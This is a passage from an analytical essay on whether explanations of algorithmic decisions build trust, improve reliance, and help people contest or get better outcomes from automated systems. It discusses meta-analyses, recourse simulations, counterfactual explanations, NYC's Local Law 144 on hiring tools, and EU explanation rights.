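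About 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability, a figure found by squaring the correlation. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 56% of the people who find a system more explainable than the typical person does would also trust it more than the typical person does, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

The narrow interval is a little misleading because it describes the average correlation across studies, and the studies differed by much more than chance would produce. Based on the spread Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

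Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews and observation, so the correlation mostly reflects what people say. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call its explanations clear. If the correlation had come entirely from experiments comparing equal groups with and without explanations, it would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Ahn and colleagues, who assigned explanations at random and measured behaviour, got estimates less than half that size. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with explanations changing what people say more than what they do.

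Explanations could still be worth having if they led to better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on this question ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). People who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice without explanations. The second comparison, which included 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of the explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, which is another reason for caution about the estimates.

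A newer and larger analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. But the gain is measured against people working without AI, so the experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association between explanations and larger gains as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

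Another of their pooled results comes closest to measuring calibration. If people knew when to follow the AI and when to follow their own judgement, a person and an AI together should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. In the experiments that allowed this comparison, the pair did worse by about a third of a standard deviation.

### Labels that people ignore

The Big Mac buyer whom Stoyanovich and colleagues describe does read the calorie label, but a label can also fail simply because people ignore it.

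This may have happened in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, by Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025). They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. About half saw graphs of how a model used the weather, the time of day and other facts. Where participants had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs did so, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Participants looked at the graphs before they knew they would have a choice, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether anyone had studied them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a rise in use of almost 18 percentage points to a fall of about 10.

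Being able to change the model's predictions made a much bigger difference. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% used the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all. As with the groups dividing goods on Spliddit, some control over the result had more effect than an explanation of how the algorithm reached it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details of a model until someone asks for them, and warning people when a case is unusual. Both suggestions would carry over to labels. Ranking Facts already does something like the first, but a warning would be new. For the résumé program, the label might include a warning that very few earlier employees had a career like this applicant's, which is probably more useful to the recruiter than the weight on experience.

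### Familiarity with AI

The commentary also suggests that people who are more familiar with AI fear it less, which would make public education another route to trust. In Hunsicker and colleagues' data, participants who said they knew more about AI did not trust their chosen system noticeably more (a correlation of 0.07), while those more familiar with similar systems trusted theirs slightly more (0.14). Participants who enjoy figuring out technology were more likely to choose a transparent system over an accurate one, perhaps because they wanted to be able to check it.

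Stoyanovich's own answer on education is a free public course. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes the course and its first results. Small groups meet for five 90-minute sessions, without a teacher or any mathematics. They learn what an algorithm is by writing down a recipe for chicken noodle soup and arguing about whose is best, and later try a simulated hiring system that heavily discriminates at a fictional company. There is also a series of comic books.

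Two groups at New York University, mostly librarians and administrative staff, rated their understanding of AI before and after the course. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the other. The first group began the course concerned and the second curious and excited, and these feelings hardly changed. Some participants became more careful, and one planned to cut down on devices that collect personal data. Learning more about AI did not reassure these participants, though the course, subtitled "Taking Control of Technology", was presumably not meant to. Only 30 people completed both surveys, all of them volunteers who rated their own understanding, so this is weak evidence about anyone else.

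### Justified distrust

A defender of interpretability could say that more trust was the wrong thing to look for. If the applicant learns that nobody with fewer than six years of experience can get an interview, she will probably trust the résumé program less, with good reason. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and others, who say that interpretable models may create distrust because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them."

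This is a good reply that changes how one should read the weak correlation. If explanations worked perfectly, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. A researcher who averaged over both kinds might then find almost no effect on trust, but would be wrong to conclude that the explanations had failed. Atf and Lewis also distinguish "trust enforcement", which means selecting information so that people will trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. A city agency that needs the public to accept its software has a motive to prefer enforcement.

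But the reply also means that explanations must pass a harder test, which is helping people tell good advice from bad. In the case of the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula made people worse at this. The experiments on reliance haven't tested the idea properly either, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Ahn, Röber, Bohlen and their colleagues each had participants work with models of a single quality. A direct test would give some people a good system and others a bad one, attach the same kind of honest label to both, and measure whether trust rose with the good system and fell with the bad one.

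## Can explanations help people contest a decision or get a better one?

Stoyanovich and colleagues write that people can exercise agency by contesting a result or by changing their behaviour in light of what they learn. The commentary never uses the word "recourse". An explanation that didn't increase trust could still be very valuable to someone who used it to get a wrong decision reversed or to succeed the next time.

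Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from getting a better one. They define contestability as having information one can use to demand that a past decision be revoked, or at least reviewed, and recourse as the ability to change a future decision. Justification, in their terms, concerns whether anyone should use the system at all, given everyone it makes decisions about.

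In the résumé example, the applicant with five years of experience and a test mark of 8 scored 18 and needed 22. If the program misread her résumé and she has seven years of experience, her correct score is 22, and she can contest the decision and demand her interview. If five years is correct, she can work for two more years and apply again, which is recourse. Whether a year of experience should count for two marks is a question of justification, and it affects every applicant.

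The employer has to show that the program is reliable and fair, but an applicant who contests a decision has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote don't expect her to prove it, because evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. The employer may also prefer that she doesn't find it. Recourse is less adversarial because both sides assume the decision was sound. If that assumption is wrong, an applicant whose résumé the program misread might spend two years earning points she already deserved.

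The commentary's idea of agency covers both contestation and recourse. Its idea of contestation is wider than Huang and Grote's, because Stoyanovich and colleagues want people to be able to contest "the computational process" as well as its outcomes. An applicant who accepts her score but thinks the formula is foolish has nothing to contest in Huang and Grote's sense. Huang and Grote chose the narrow definition because finding a mistake in one's own case requires different information than judging the whole system. This seems sensible, but many real disputes, such as the one over Stuyvesant's entrance exam, are about the rule itself.

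### The people left out in Portugal

Stoyanovich's later paper with Bell and Nov, *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), names recourse as one of six goals that someone might have in making a system transparent. The others are validity (checking that the system is properly built), trust, fairness, privacy, and learning and support. The paper treats trust and recourse as separate goals, so an explanation can achieve one without the other. One of its examples under "trust" is a person who learns enough about a system to distrust it. It defines recourse as taking some action against an outcome, such as appealing a rejected loan, so the term includes what Huang and Grote call contestation.

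Bell and colleagues want designers to start with the people who need to understand a system, then work out what those people want to achieve and which questions they need answered, and only then choose a technique. Their example is software that Portugal's national employment agency uses to rate unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors use the ratings to decide who gets retraining, résumé help or job-search training.

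The developers gave counsellors a list of the factors that most raised or lowered each person's rating, and agency officials received an audit of the system for bias. Nobody designed an explanation for the unemployed people, though they may have good reasons to object. Bell and colleagues point out that someone rated low risk may want to appeal for a higher risk rating because she thinks her risk is high and she needs more help.

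Counsellors could pass on advice about lowering a high risk, but the ratings rely partly on age, time out of work, and economic trends, which advice won't change. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the explanations made counsellors more confident in their decisions but made the decisions somewhat worse.

### Advice that stops working

Suppose the applicant with five years of experience takes the advice implied by the formula. She works for two more years, applies again and scores exactly 22. But the employer sets the cut-off by how many people its managers have time to interview, other applicants have improved too, and the cut-off is now 24. She has done what would have been enough and still doesn't get an interview. (A perfect test mark would now get her to 24, although two years earlier it would have made no difference.)

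Fonseca, Bell, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Setting the Right Expectations*. They started with 100 imaginary people competing for ten places a round, which could represent loans. A model scored everyone, and the ten highest scorers got a place and left. The others received advice on the easiest way to reach the lowest score that had earned a place. Some acted on it, between 8 and 12 newcomers arrived, and the next round began. The researchers ran the 50-round simulation 20 times for each combination of settings.

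They measured the reliability of recourse among people who had lost in an earlier round and had now reached the previous round's cut-off, which gave them reason to expect a place. Reliability is the share of these people who got one. If 20 people reach the old cut-off and 8 get a place, reliability is 0.4.

In the simplest version, people either followed the advice exactly or ignored it. The cut-off hardly moved, but reliability tended to fall in every setting. This sounds contradictory until one considers where the advice sends people. Everyone who follows it lands exactly on the old cut-off, so there are soon many more people tied at that score than there are places. Reliability was close to zero when about half or more of the losers acted on the advice each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. (Fonseca and colleagues sometimes describe the setting that controls this as the difficulty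 of acting on advice, but in their formula a higher value means that more people act.)

In other versions, people could fall short of the advice or do better than it required, and the advice's reliability varied a lot from round to round. When only eight or nine newcomers arrived for the ten places and people's willingness to act stayed constant, the cut-off fell over time. The advice was then reliable, but people who followed it worked harder than they needed to. The cut-off stays the same only when the number of people above it matches the number of places, which rarely happened.

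All of this is simulated, including how people respond to advice, so it doesn't show how often real advice fails. The result also depends on there being a fixed number of places. An employer that interviewed everyone with 22 points would keep its promise however many applicants improved. But advice can go out of date even without rivals, as De Toni, Teso and colleagues show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). They kept the model fixed and let people's circumstances follow a trend. Methods for generating advice, including some designed to be robust, failed more often as the trend got stronger. For instance, a borrower might raise her income by the recommended amount but still be refused because her debts had grown. De Toni and colleagues offer a method that accounts for such trends, but it needs a good estimate of how people's circumstances will change.

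Fonseca and colleagues suggest the simpler step of attaching a date and a probability to the advice. The applicant would learn how likely it is that 22 points will still be enough in two years. The employer would have to estimate this from how many people apply, how many reapply and how much they improve. The estimate might be poor, but telling the applicant "you need 22" implies a certainty that the employer doesn't have.

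### Finding the mistake

Most advice of this kind takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two more years of experience, you would have got an interview". Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand. The lawyers and computer scientists who popularised them hoped they would also help people contest decisions, but Huang and Grote are doubtful.

"The Imperative of Interpretable Machines" gives an example of a plain mistake, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system rates her debt-to-income ratio as too high. Perhaps someone typed in a wrong number, the data are old, or the formula for the ratio is wrong. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that hers is already below it. But there are usually many true counterfactuals, and the bank might give her one about something other than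 the ratio.

The same could happen with the résumé program. Another applicant might have seven years of experience and a test mark of 8 that someone has recorded as a 4. She would score 18 instead of 22. A program that searches for a realistic improvement might correctly tell her that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, but that would give her no reason to check the test mark.

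Huang and Grote recommend a much simpler remedy for wrong data, which is to ask people to confirm that their records are correct. People overlook things and sometimes don't read what they are sent, so Huang and Grote are too optimistic when they write that this guarantees that any error will come to light. Aisha would also miss a faulty formula unless the bank showed her the ratio it had calculated as well as her debts and income. But asking her to check her records is surely a better way to catch a mistyped number than hoping that a counterfactual happens to reveal it.

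Counterfactuals are more useful for finding discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she were white and everything else were the same, she has strong grounds for a complaint. She would not get that counterfactual as advice, because advice has to concern things people can change, and complaints of discrimination mostly concern things they can't. A single explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes, and a company that can choose which one to give has little reason to choose the one that could get it sued.

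Giving people every relevant counterfactual would be a lot of work. Huang and Grote imagine a model that would still reject someone if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. Two characteristics give three counterfactuals to check, and six give 63, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

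Huang and Grote propose letting people who have received a decision put their own "what if" questions to the model. This would give people more control and let them use what they know about their own lives. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers a person could reconstruct the model or learn private information about others. People might also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose rejections for low-skilled jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm might not have realised that the disorder had anything to do with the tests. They therefore suggest that case workers help people choose their questions, which would make counterfactuals considerably more expensive to provide.

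Even a well-chosen question can get a misleading answer. The résumé program doesn't use an applicant's sex, so asking what would have happened to a man with the same record will always show no difference, even if women lose points because they have taken more career breaks. Huang and Grote mention the problem of such stand-ins for a protected characteristic only in a footnote. Repeated questions don't solve it unless someone also compares results across groups.

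### Labels for job applicants in New York

Stoyanovich has proposed labels that would help job applicants contest a hiring decision or get a better one. She proposed them in connection with New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers software that scores or ranks applicants. The law requires an independent auditor to test the software for racial and gender bias every year. The employer has to publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

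Stoyanovich (2023), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, told the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, that she did not consider the audits its most important part. Without enough information about what a tool looks for, she argued, applicants cannot contest its decisions. She recommended two labels:

- A posting label would summarise the screening process before anyone applies, so that people could opt out of parts of it or ask for an adjustment, for example because of a disability.
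- A decision label would go to people who were turned down. It would show how their qualifications measured up to the requirements, how they compared with other applicants, and how the system had extracted the information about them.

The decision label addresses several of the difficulties above. The applicant whose test mark was recorded as a 4 could see that mark if the label included the recorded values. Information about other applicants would show her that the cut-off depends on them. Stoyanovich also wanted employers to disclose why the qualifications were relevant to the job, which is part of a justification. NYU Tandon's *Hiring and AI*, summarising her proposal, reports that the labels could also be useful to employers, who often don't know what their software selects for.

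Stoyanovich and her collaborators had tested two products that are supposed to infer personality from application materials. One of them, Crystal, frequently gave a different personality profile when it received the same résumé as plain text instead of a PDF. A rejected applicant who learned this would have excellent grounds for demanding a review, but few applicants would think to ask whether the file format affected their result. An auditor is much more likely to find this sort of fault, so Stoyanovich also wanted audits to check whether the tools work.

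The current law gives applicants much less. It doesn't require employers to explain a rejection or offer a human review, and it doesn't limit how biased a tool may be. Five months after enforcement began, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers were responding to the law. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports posted by 18 and notices posted by 13.

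The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and have different obligations. A recruiter who says she gives the résumé score slightly less weight than her own impression may have no obligations, though the applicant with 18 points might be rejected either way.

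Nearly all the published audits showed each group being selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. But employers with worse results have an obvious reason to keep them private, which makes this less reassuring. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. DCWP invites people to report employers who have broken the rules on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, but the lack of known complaints is not very surprising, since an applicant who never received a notice may not know that there was a tool to complain about.

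In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the most detailed figures. DCWP had received two complaints. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The auditors also made 12 calls to test how complaints were handled, and only three reached the right place. DLA Piper reported that DCWP accepted most of the recommendations.

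Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine, who took over DCWP in early 2026, has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). That should produce more audits and notices under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant would still have no right to anything like a decision label.

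### Rights in the European Union

European law gives individuals more ways to challenge decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions have the right to contest them and to have a human intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a copy of their personal data. Huang and Grote recommend roughly this kind of data access for catching wrong inputs.

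The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that last phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used the personal data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company could therefore perhaps satisfy the court with an explanation that is true and easy to follow but doesn't help anyone find the mistake.

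The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to many uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, when the decision seriously affects someone. Unlike the GDPR's right to contest, it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, which is how most hiring software is used. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.
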